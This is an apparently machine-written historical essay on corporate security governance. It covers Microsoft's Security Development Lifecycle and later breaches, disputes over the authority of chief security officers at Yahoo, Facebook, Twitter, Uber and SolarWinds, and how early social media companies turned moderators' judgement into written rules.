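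*Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) noted that Microsoft later put the cost of the security review of Windows Server 2003 at $200 million. The review also delayed the release by about a year. That delay is better evidence of authority than the memo, because the company gave up sales for security work.

### What the Security Development Lifecycle requires

Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, did even more damage in 2003. Microsoft could not halt a whole division for every product, and in 2004 Lipner's group asked senior leaders to make security work a permanent part of development. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, ended the meeting early. "We're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore," he said, by Lipner's account. The Security Development Lifecycle took effect on July 1, 2004.

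*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) sets out the rules of Microsoft's mandatory security process. The process covered software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run in an organization or connect to a network. A stand-alone game for very young children was exempt, provided it did not weaken the security of the computer it ran on. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year.

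Suppose a team is building a program for viewing photographs. In the requirements phase, it asks the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. In the design phase, the developers list every way outside data can reach the program. They also write a threat model, which identifies what an attacker might want, how they could get it and what would prevent it. For the photo viewer, an obvious threat is a picture file built to make the program run an attacker's code. The central team considered threat modeling the most valuable step, although bug counts understate its value because it prevents many flaws from being written.

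During implementation, the developers follow coding rules, use tools to scan their code for known kinds of error, and review it by hand. They also use *fuzzing*, which here would mean feeding the viewer thousands of damaged picture files to see whether any crash it. In the verification phase, the whole team searches the finished program again for errors, including in code carried over from earlier versions.

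The central team then carries out the Final Security Review. Its members question the developers, re-examine bugs that the developers had dismissed as harmless and, for a major release, try to break in. If they break in easily, Lipner and Howard say the team should fix the flaws and also go back to the earlier phases to find out what went wrong. After release, engineers investigate each reported flaw and use what they learn to improve the tools.

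Under Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a later version of the rules, the adviser can approve the product, approve it with recorded exceptions, or refuse. A refusal blocks the release, but the product team can appeal. The team and the adviser then write a report on the risk and the business reasons for accepting it, which normally goes to the executive in charge of the product and the executive responsible for security and privacy. Unlike Budd's colleagues in 2001, the adviser therefore had a veto, though senior managers could overrule it, and doing so left a written record. The rules do not specify which executive prevails if the two disagree, and they cannot show how often the adviser's refusals were upheld.

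The reviewers were independent of the developers they checked, but Microsoft kept their team small on purpose. Lipner and Howard wanted the product groups to remain responsible for security and pay for the work.

### Counting vulnerabilities before and after

Microsoft published its first results in 2004. A Microsoft engineer who repeated them on a company blog was especially pleased that the new version of the web server had needed no security bulletins in almost a year. Information Age's *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* reported that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, had counted the alerts for the two server systems himself and found a much smaller improvement than Microsoft had reported. In 2005 the company gave figures for a longer period, which the blog post *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005) quotes from the *New York Times*.

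| Comparison | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, serious bulletins, Microsoft's count | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| The same products, alerts, Wilcox's count | First 320 days | 28 | 15 | 46% |
| The same products, bulletins, Microsoft's count | About two and a half years | 69 | 41 | 41% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after its security update | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
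| Exchange 2000, before and after its security update | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Office XP and Office 2003 | First 594 days | 11 | 6 | 45% |

Every comparison shows a fall, but its size depends on who counted and what they included. Some of the dispute was about severity ratings. Microsoft had three levels when it released Windows 2000 and later added a fourth, "important", just below "critical". In *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), the company replied that it had re-rated all the old bulletins under the new rules. That makes the two columns comparable, but it also means Microsoft chose the ratings in a comparison it wanted to come out well.

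A bulletin is also a poor unit of measurement. *Microsoft Releases Flurry of 'Critical' Patches* (Wagner, 2004) described one bulletin that fixed fourteen flaws. One was in the part of Windows that handles logins, and Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* rated it critical on Windows 2000 but low on Windows Server 2003. Users of the newer system were safer even though it contained the same flaw. That benefit shows up in a count of serious bulletins but not in a count of all bulletins, which may explain part of the gap between 78% and 41%.

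The number of security bulletins Microsoft issues in a year does not track the harm caused by attacks. The company issued 100 in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). The total was lowest in 2001, when the Code Red and Nimda worms spread.

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was too early for conclusive claims, and before-and-after counts cannot rule out other causes, such as researchers turning their attention to different products. A later test by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, avoids some of these problems. He fuzzed several versions of Office and, according to Lipner, found almost a hundred bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. Fuzzing finds only certain kinds of flaw, but the result doesn't depend on how Microsoft grouped or rated its bulletins. The lifecycle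 very probably made Microsoft's products more secure, but nobody has measured the improvement well.

### The 2014 break-up

By 2014 the response center, the lifecycle and the company's privacy specialists all belonged to a central Trustworthy Computing group under Scott Charney, a former Justice Department attorney. That September Microsoft broke up the group as part of a plan to cut 18,000 jobs. Some of its staff lost their jobs. Most of the security staff moved to the Cloud and Enterprise Division, and the privacy staff moved to the legal department (Lemos, 2014, *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*).

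Charney defended the change in a post for Microsoft. He argued that the group's methods suited boxed products that came out every three years, but cloud services changed constantly and government hackers were attacking them. Security staff inside the engineering division, he said, could make decisions faster. He would still run the lifecycle for the whole company, and he insisted, "I was the architect of these changes." Budd, who had left Microsoft by then, agreed that security specialists were more useful inside product groups, where they could raise problems before anyone had built anything. Microsoft later faced the same choice between central and embedded staff with its AI ethics teams.

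Brad Hill, a security engineer at eBay, observed in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shutting Down Trustworthy Computing Unit* that veterans of the Trustworthy Computing group already led security at Google, Facebook, Adobe and dozens of other firms. Those firms benefited, but Microsoft had lost people who knew how to argue with its product groups.

### A warning about forged logins

Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, began investigating a puzzling break-in at a large technology company in 2016. He eventually found a weakness in a Microsoft product that let employees use both their employer's own servers and its cloud services with a single login. An intruder who got into one of those servers could copy a secret key, use it to forge login credentials and enter the cloud accounts as any employee, leaving almost no trace. Harris told ProPublica that he spent years trying to get Microsoft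 to act.

The response center turned Harris down because an attacker would first have to control the customer's own server. The center's staff considered that server to be the "security boundary", a term they had not yet formally defined. Harris then proposed to the product's managers that Microsoft tell customers to switch off the single login until it had a permanent fix. By his account, a manager replied that this could annoy the federal government, endanger a huge Pentagon contract and remove an advantage over a competitor. Harris also appealed to Bharat Shah, the vice president who oversaw both the response center and security for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but Shah sent him back to the center.

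Harris left in August 2020. Four months later the US government learned that Russian hackers had broken into several of its agencies. The operation is known as SolarWinds, after a software company whose updates the hackers had corrupted. They had used the weakness Harris described to steal data from the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login.

Other former employees told ProPublica that the center's influence had faded since the Gates memo. The center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and had too few people to handle them. One former employee said staff learned to look for reasons to label a report "won't fix". Product managers earned promotion by releasing features, especially in Azure, which was trying to catch up with Amazon. This was what Bromley and Powell call policy–practice decoupling, since the company still told employees to put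 security first but rewarded them for something else.

Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints from the time, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. Microsoft said that several reviews had assessed the issue and that its judgment matched the industry's consensus. The claim of consensus has some support. The security firm CyberArk found the same weakness in 2017, and when it told about ten researchers from various companies, they asked what the big deal was.

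### The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

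The hackers had a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so after a large cloud outage that year was linked to this work. It had no automatic system ready, so the old key stayed valid. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let it open business and government email too. Microsoft did not detect the intrusion. The State Department did, by noticing odd activity in a log that it could see only because it paid for a premium license. When the Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

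Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the credentials it issued so that it could recognize a forgery. The Board also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for more than six months. It called the company's security culture "inadequate", quoted the Gates memo at length and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". Among other things, it recommended direct oversight by the chief executive and directors, and suggested that Microsoft prioritize security over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

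### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board published its report. After the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "Do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority, much as Gates had in 2002. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

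Under the initiative, Microsoft also promised in May 2024 to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against its security plans. Every employee's performance review now covers security, Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reported. Of all the changes, these respond most directly to the complaint that only features earned promotion. Their strength depends on how much pay an executive loses for a poor security record, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the announcement of its July 2026 progress report, doesn't give that figure.

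Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into its security effort. That is about 22 times the labor of the 2002 halt, if 8,500 people stopped work for two months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* dismissed the claim that this was the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products as it did in 2002. A rich company can hire engineers without giving up any launches, so the 2002 halt showed more clearly what Microsoft was willing to sacrifice.

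Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), so ten fall outside those groups if the list has not changed. Phishing-resistant login protection covers 99.97% of user-device pairs. Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications and now relies on deputy chief information security officers and a central risk register to hold managers to account. These steps close routes that attackers use, but the figures measure only defenses, and a company that completes most of the steps can still suffer a serious intrusion through the part it missed.

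### Whether the break-up caused the failures

The main evidence against the 2014 reorganization is Harris's experience. The response center ended up under an executive responsible for the security of Azure, a business under heavy pressure to grow. When Harris appealed above the center, he reached the same executive. "There's no place to go," he said of Microsoft. A separate group with its own leader would at least have given him another senior person to appeal to.

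The dates fit the 2023 intrusion less well. Hackers attacked the login systems of technology companies in 2009 and 2011, and the Board faulted Microsoft for not rebuilding its own systems in response, as its rivals had. The central group was still in place for several of the years when Microsoft left those systems as they were. Budd dates the group as a separate organization only to 2008, and he argues that Microsoft had made most of the important changes before then.

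Charney's point about the cloud is another possible explanation. The lifecycle was designed to find flaws before a product shipped, so its reviews would not catch a key that grew too old on a running service. But this excuses only part of the failure, because the software that accepted a consumer key for government email contained a design error, which threat modeling is supposed to catch.

Pressure from the top explains more of the record. In 2001 the response center sat inside a product organization and engineers ignored it. Their resistance gave way when Gates and Ballmer made security mandatory. By 2017 the center was again inside a product organization, and the chief executive's most urgent demand was cloud growth. On this view, the break-up may have been as much a result of security's lower priority as a cause of it, although Charney denied that the company had lost focus.

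The reorganization probably made it easier to set Harris's warning aside, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the 2023 intrusion. Even the first judgment is uncertain, because researchers outside Microsoft had also treated the weakness as minor, and a more independent center might have done the same. A firmer answer would require the center's records, particularly the share of serious reported flaws it declined to fix before and after 2014, and how often executives overruled a security adviser who had refused a release.

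## Chief security officers and the limits of their authority, 1995 to 2025

At Microsoft, Andrew Harris could not take his warning to a senior security executive independent of the cloud business. Many companies have tried to avoid this problem by appointing a senior executive for security. The usual title is chief information security officer (CISO), though some companies leave out "information". The officer normally has a staff, a budget and regular contact with the company's leaders. Those leaders can still make decisions without consulting the officer, and they can dismiss an officer who objects.

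### Steve Katz at Citicorp

The first chief security officer post followed a theft at Citibank. Prosecutors said that Vladimir Levin, a software engineer in St. Petersburg, broke into a Citibank computer in New York from his apartment and, with several accomplices, wired more than $10 million to accounts around the world (Harmon, *Hacking Theft of $10 Million From Citibank Revealed*, 1995). The bank said it had recovered all but $400,000.

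The board of Citicorp, Citibank's parent company, told its chief executive to recruit a security executive, according to SecurityWeek. Citicorp chose Steve Katz, who had joined the bank Morgan Guaranty in 1984 to set up a security department. A recruiter approached him about the post, and Katz recalled in ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023) that nobody had held the title of chief information security officer (CISO) before.

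Katz learned only after accepting the job that Citicorp would announce the theft a month after he started. The public first heard his name in newspaper and broadcast reports about the theft, which had happened before he arrived. His wife told him, "Your reputation is over," according to Cybersecurity Ventures. He kept the job for six years. He had an advantage that many later officers lacked, because the board had asked for the post after a measurable loss.

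### Yahoo's email scanning

In October 2016 Reuters reported, citing unnamed former employees, that Yahoo had built a program to search its customers' incoming email for a string of characters that US intelligence officials wanted. According to the Reuters passage quoted in Techdirt's *Yahoo Secretly Built Software To Scan All Emails*, chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell went to the company's email engineers without involving the security team.

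The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the CISO, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. According to Fortune (2016), he told his staff that the company had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read stored emails. He did not mention any dispute when he announced in June 2015 that he was joining Facebook.

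Yahoo first replied that it was a law-abiding company, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Yahoo later called the Reuters report misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that people were also questioning the accuracy of the whole report.

If the former employees were right, Stamos could not use whatever authority he had, because he did not know about the program. A security review might have caught the flaw he described, but nobody requested one. Mayer and Bell may have had a partial defence, since a classified order can restrict whom a company tells. But they had told the email engineers, and it is hard to see why they could not also have told one person responsible for security.

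### Facebook disperses its security group

Stamos became Facebook's chief security officer and soon disagreed with its policy staff about how much to reveal about Russia's use of the platform. He wanted the company to reveal more. The policy staff, who answered to the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wanted to be more cautious, according to PYMNTS's *Facebook’s Chief Security Officer Steps Down*. In December 2017 Facebook gave his daily duties to other managers.

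The following month, Facebook moved most of Stamos's staff into groups under other executives, which helped prompt his decision to leave, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Fox Business' *Facebook security chief plans to step down*. Dark Reading's *Facebook CISO Stamos to Depart from the Social Media Firm* (2018) repeated the *New York Times*' report that his team shrank from 120 people to three. Stamos disputed parts of the *Times*' account in an internal memo, according to Fortune (2018).

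Facebook told the Washington Examiner in March 2018 that Stamos "continues to be the Chief Security Officer" and that he led its work on emerging risks. He wrote on Twitter that he was still fully engaged, though his role had changed. Neither statement contradicts the report that he had lost most of his staff. He stayed until August, partly because executives thought an earlier departure would look bad, and then left for Stanford University.

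Facebook did not plan to replace him. The Daily Beast reported that the company's security staff would instead work with the product and engineering teams. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement in 2014. But the original dispute was about what to tell the public, and an engineer inside a product team has little standing to argue about that with the chief operating officer.

### Twitter and Peiter Zatko

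Peiter Zatko, a famous hacker known as "Mudge", joined Twitter as head of security in November 2020 and reported directly to the chief executive. Twitter fired him on January 19, 2022, and its chief information security officer, Rinki Sethi, left the same week, according to The Stack. That July, Zatko sent a long disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and to other government bodies.

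Zatko alleged that Twitter's systems were badly protected and that the company put growth ahead of removing spam. According to his complaint, as described in *Whistleblower alleges Twitter deceived regulators on security and spam* (Zahn and Katersky, 2022), some employees could earn $10 million bonuses for increasing the number of daily users. Zatko also said that the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, had undermined his attempts to give the board a full account of the vulnerabilities.

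Twitter told CNN (2022) that it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". It called his disclosure a "false narrative" full of inconsistencies and said that security and privacy had long been priorities. The two accounts could both be partly true, since Zatko could have managed his department badly and still been right about its servers. His allegation about the board is the most relevant to his authority. He reported directly to the chief executive, as many security chiefs want to, and by his account this gave the chief executive control over what the directors heard.

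### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating a 2014 data breach at the company. Sullivan briefed the agency's staff on Uber's data security and testified about the company's encryption. In August 2016 he also became deputy general counsel.

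That October, hackers broke into Uber in nearly the same way as in 2014. They found login keys in Uber's code and used them to download unencrypted records, including the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked the hackers down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. These facts come from the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

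Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell the general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him falsely that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. In 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. On appeal he argued that silence is obstruction only if the silent person has a duty to speak, and that any duty to inform the FTC belonged to Uber. In March 2025 the appeal court upheld the convictions without deciding whether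 he was right about silence. It reasoned that jurors who found he had withheld information to impede the FTC must also have found he had willfully caused Uber to break its duty, which is itself a crime. It also held that an agreement signed afterwards could not make the hackers' break-in lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court declined on June 29, 2026, to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026).

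Sullivan was convicted for what he did after the breach, so the ruling does not make security chiefs criminally liable whenever hackers succeed. His two titles made the concealment easier, because he ran the security program and helped describe it to the agency investigating it. In this case, the safety function itself needed a check. But prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, so the case also supports the fear that the security chief will answer alone for something the chief executive knew about.

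### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Attackers had used the company's software updates to attack US agencies in 2020. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the suit was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO. The SEC made sweeping allegations of fraud and weak controls, based on the company's statements about its security and the 2020 attack (Tannenbaum, Rudawski et al., *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025).

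Security officers worried that what they wrote internally could be used against them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported a fear that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments. Suppose an officer writes a memo warning that old servers are insecure, while the company's website praises its security. The memo helps executives decide what to fix, but a regulator could also use it to argue that the officer knew the website was misleading. A cautious officer might then stop writing such memos, and the company would know less about its risks.

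In 2024 the judge dismissed much of the case, leaving only fraud claims, and in July 2025 the parties reached a settlement in principle, according to the law firm Freshfields. They never completed it. On November 20, 2025, after the SEC's head of enforcement changed, the agency dropped the case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion".

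SolarWinds called the result a vindication and said that its team had "acted with integrity throughout", Sivesind reported in *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (2025). That claim is stronger than the outcome supports, because although the SEC never proved fraud, no court found that Brown's statements were accurate. Security chiefs in Brown's position therefore have little guidance on how far a public statement can differ from an internal memo.

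### Leverage and blame

Personal liability can make it easier for a security officer to resist pressure from above. An officer who might face charges for a false statement has a good reason to refuse to sign it, and a chief executive who insists is asking a colleague to risk prosecution. Pressure from regulators may also raise the officer's rank. Among large companies, the share of CISOs with executive-level titles rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Channel Insider's *CISOs Increasingly Positioned as Executive Leaders* attributes a steeper rise at public companies to scrutiny by regulators and boards.

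Liability can also make the officer a convenient person to blame, especially when others control the budget. *The CISO Report* (2025) from Splunk, which sells security software, found that only 29% of CISOs thought they had the proper budget for their security goals, and 21% said someone had pressed them not to report a compliance problem. In the same report, 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their employer ignored compliance requirements, though it is much easier to say this in a survey than to risk one's job. In the 2026 edition, which surveyed 650 CISOs, 78% worried about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier.

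An executive who overrules the chief security officer may have to put that decision in writing, as under Microsoft's development rules. Without such a record, investigators may find only the officer's signature on a risky decision.

### Whom the security chief should report to

Most CISOs still answer to a head of technology. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 662 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. In that survey, 64% reported into IT, and 52% said they could no longer fully manage the range of their duties. Only 11% reported to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). An earlier IANS report found that 74% reported to a chief information or technology officer (Sutherland, *The state of the chief information security officer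 role*, 2024), so the arrangement may be slowly becoming less common.

Surveys of who CISOs report to need careful reading. Splunk first published that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, then corrected this in February 2025 to say that they "interact" with the chief executive. A CISO can interact with the chief executive every week and still depend on someone else for a budget and a promotion.

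Critics of the usual arrangement, in which the security chief reports to the head of technology, point to a conflict of interest. A head of technology is rewarded for keeping systems running, cutting costs and delivering new features, while a security chief may need to shut a system down to repair it. Zach Lewis, a university CISO, told CSO Online that a boss might refuse a repair because it would affect their bonus. Flavio Villanustre, a CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, also saw the conflict but warned that moving the security chief to the legal or finance department could damage cooperation with the IT staff who have to make the repairs.

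Fortune (2024) reported that having the security officer report to the chief executive lets security staff contribute while the company is still planning a new venture. Dark Reading published the opposing argument, that this arrangement takes the officer out of daily operations and makes it easier for operations staff to hide problems. The Yahoo and Twitter disputes suggest a further weakness, because the reported conflict in both was with the chief executive, and a higher position under the same person would not have resolved it.

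Direct access to the board would help with that conflict, particularly if the directors also had to approve the officer's dismissal. Internal auditors have a similar arrangement under their profession's model. But directors may not know enough to use what they hear, since only 29% of the CISOs in Splunk's 2025 survey said their board had a member with security expertise. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) found that 95% of CISOs regularly updated their boards, but that directors mostly just listened.

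Boards may also judge security by the wrong measure. In Splunk's 2025 survey, 45% of board members ranked compliance status among the top measures of a CISO's success, compared with 15% of CISOs. A CISO who reported to such a board would be more independent of the chief executive but would have more reason to spend time proving compliance instead of preventing attacks.

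## Social media companies turn staff judgement into written rules, 2004 to 2016

Chief security officers often had little influence on their companies' decisions despite their senior titles. The first people who policed Facebook and YouTube held junior jobs, but they decided almost by themselves what millions of users could post. From about 2006 the companies turned those decisions into manuals, which thousands of contractors later applied. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick reconstructed this change from leaked manuals and interviews. She interviewed mostly the people who wrote the rules, so the paper is a better guide to what they intended than to how well the rules worked.

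### One-page lists at Facebook and YouTube

According to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), employees at first handled complaints about offensive posts much as they might handle forgotten passwords. Charlotte Willner, who worked in customer service at Facebook, recalled that most of her training in reviewing posts was to take down anything that made her feel bad in her gut. The written guidance was a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, with no reasons given.

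Dave Willner, who later married her and went on to lead trust and safety at OpenAI, joined Facebook in 2008. In 2009 he moved to a new team of about twelve people who specialized in reviewing content. Facebook already had about 100 million users, but he told Barrett that the team did not feel overwhelmed. Most users, and most of the reviewers, were American students or recent graduates.

In mid-2006, 60 people reviewed flagged videos at YouTube. Ten of them formed the Safety, Quality, and User Advocacy Department, or SQUAD, which worked around the clock from a one-page list. Type Investigations (2016) reports that they argued over cases, asking "Can I share this video with my family?", and took the most controversial ones to the founders. That fall, YouTube's lawyer and its heads of policy and support used the team's data and examples to write a booklet of rules about six pages long.

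Google bought YouTube in October 2006 and put Nicole Wong, a free-speech lawyer who had joined Google in 2004, in charge of its content policies. Two videos that appeared after Saddam Hussein's execution that December broke the rules. Wong's team kept the hanging video for its historical value and removed the video of his corpse as gratuitous violence. In 2007 the team removed an untitled video of four men beating a man in a cell. YouTube restored it after journalists and protesters explained that an Egyptian activist had posted it as evidence of police abuse, and Wong's team had to write another exception to the rule against violence.

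### Twitter's first safety post

Del Harvey did volunteer work against online predators before taking Twitter's first safety job, and later became the company's vice president for trust and safety. In an account quoted by the Cato Institute, Harvey said that a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day on Twitter, and that even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the rest would come to 150,000 a month.

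Twitter, where Harvey worked, preferred not to interfere with users' speech. Its 2009 rules promised not to monitor or censor users' content except in limited circumstances. Klonick writes that Twitter developed no internal process for reviewing and removing posts, while Barrett says it gave its early moderators bare-bones instructions. On either account, a safety team had little to enforce.

Twitter employed a safety specialist long before its leaders wanted strict rules. In 2014 harassment campaigns against women in the video game industry drew worldwide attention to Twitter's problem with abuse. The next year its chief executive, Dick Costolo, wrote in a memo, which soon leaked, that the company had been bad at dealing with abuse "for years". Twitter then banned revenge porn and the promotion of violence against people because of their race, religion or sex.

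### From standards to rules

Lawyers distinguish between standards, such as "don't drive too fast", and rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A standard can fit unusual cases, but two honest people may apply it differently. A rule is easier to enforce and leaves less room for prejudice, but it will forbid some harmless conduct and allow some that is harmful.

Facebook's standards worked while its reviewers had similar backgrounds to one another and to the users. That changed as mobile phones brought in users from many more countries. By 2010 the in-house team could not keep up with users' reports of spam, pornography and violence. Facebook had opened an office in Dublin in 2009, and in 2010 it set up another in Hyderabad, India, with an outsourcing company. Contractors cost less, and Facebook could add or drop them quickly. Willner told Barrett that outsourcing was "strictly a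 business-ops decision" made with little debate.

New reviewers needed more than a list of bad things. Willner pointed out that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He set out to replace value judgements with features reviewers could see. In his comparison, Facebook could not tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, but it could tell them to delete photos of orange hats. His first draft, written largely in 2009, ran to about 15,000 words. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer whom Facebook hired as global policy manager, led a group of six that turned it into a working manual. The group, which was separate from the operations staff, also published rules for users called the Community Standards.

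Trainees in Hyderabad received a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general standard, which was to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two Hoffman saw a spike in wrong decisions, because the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. The reviewers may well have agreed with each other, but their judgement differed from that of Facebook's American managers. Detailed rules let the managers' judgement prevail in an office on another continent.

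Robyn Caplan, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, interviewed representatives of ten platforms for the 2018 study *Content or Context Moderation?*, which describes three approaches. In the "artisanal" approach, a small in-house team, normally of 5 to 200 people, makes policy and applies it case by case. Companies with an "industrial" approach separate the policy staff from the people who enforce the rules. Facebook and Google moved from the artisanal approach to the industrial one. On "community-reliant" sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, a small policy team sets general rules and volunteers enforce them, often adding their own.

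Facebook's moderation system had three levels. Contractors and support staff, in countries such as the Philippines, Mexico and Turkey, did most of the daily work. They could confirm that a post broke the rules, decide that it did not, or escalate it. Supervisors took urgent cases such as suicide threats. Lawyers and policy staff at American offices handled what the supervisors could not settle.

Facebook checked accuracy by giving the same post to several reviewers and sending it to a supervisor if they disagreed. Supervisors also rechecked random samples. Reviewers had to be quick as well. Users flagged more than a million items a day, and in 2016 Facebook had about 4,500 moderators. Even if all of them worked every day, each would have had about 220 items per eight-hour shift, or roughly two minutes per item. Duplicate reviews and days off reduced that time, and companies expected many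 decisions within seconds.

For some material, software could replace the reviewer. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program, turns a picture into shades of grey, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. The numbers form a signature that still matches if somebody alters the picture. A platform can compare it with the signatures of about 720,000 known images of child sexual abuse and block a match before anyone sees it. This works because the software only has to recognize known pictures, not interpret new ones.

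### A threat judged by a standard and by a rule

In 2008, Facebook told its reviewers to rely on gut feeling, so two reviewers could follow their instructions and still reach opposite decisions about the same post. Suppose a user wrote, "I'm going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party." One reviewer might find this frightening and delete it. Another might see Lisa's friends laughing in the comments, take it for a joke and leave it up.

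The sentence comes from a manual, leaked in 2012, that the contractor oDesk wrote as an approximation of Facebook's rules. Under its main test, a threat is credible if it gives three of four details (time, place, method and a specific target) and is possible to carry out. The post names a method, a target and a place, so the reviewer must send it to a supervisor, whatever the friends' comments suggest. The manual's example of a threat that is not credible is a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve, which has a time, a method and a target but is impossible to carry out.

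Suppose Lisa's former boyfriend writes, "Lisa H. knows what's coming to her." A reviewer using the old standard might look at his earlier posts, become alarmed and remove this one. Under the test, it does not count as a credible threat because it contains only a target. Lisa could still get it removed by reporting it as bullying, but that report would not send it to a supervisor as a possible crime. Reviewers who use the test will agree with each other about both posts, but both decisions may be wrong.

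### The case for the same rules everywhere

Facebook applied its Community Standards worldwide. Willner supported this because he thought regional rules would make conversations between people in different countries incoherent and very hard to moderate. For example, if a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports it, it is not obvious which country's rules should apply. Caplan found that companies also wanted consistent rules because these are clearer to users and easier for employees to enforce.

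In November 2006 the Thai government said it would block YouTube unless Google removed twenty videos, some of which showed the king with feet on his head. Insulting the king was a crime in Thailand, but Nicole Wong, a Google lawyer, at first saw only "a stupid Photoshop". She then went to Thailand, where she met people who wept as they described the insults, and she asked herself what right a lawyer in California had to overrule them. Google hid the videos only in Thailand, and left those that criticized the military available there.

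Uniform rules also reflected particular cultures and governments. The Facebook team tried not to simply copy American law, but Willner conceded that even the company's mission of connecting the world was not culturally neutral. Under the leaked manual, reviewers had to escalate every attack on Atatürk and every map of Kurdistan. When Facebook removed something to comply with a country's demands, it removed it for everyone, so one government's restrictions could affect users in other countries.

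### What the manuals gained and lost

Facebook went from one reviewer for every eight million users, when Willner's team began, to one for about every 378,000 in 2016. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* notes that before the early 2000s, companies often enforced their policies inconsistently and gave little thought to appeals. Written rules helped more with consistency than with appeals. When Klonick wrote in 2018, Facebook users could appeal the loss of a profile or page, but not the removal of a single post.

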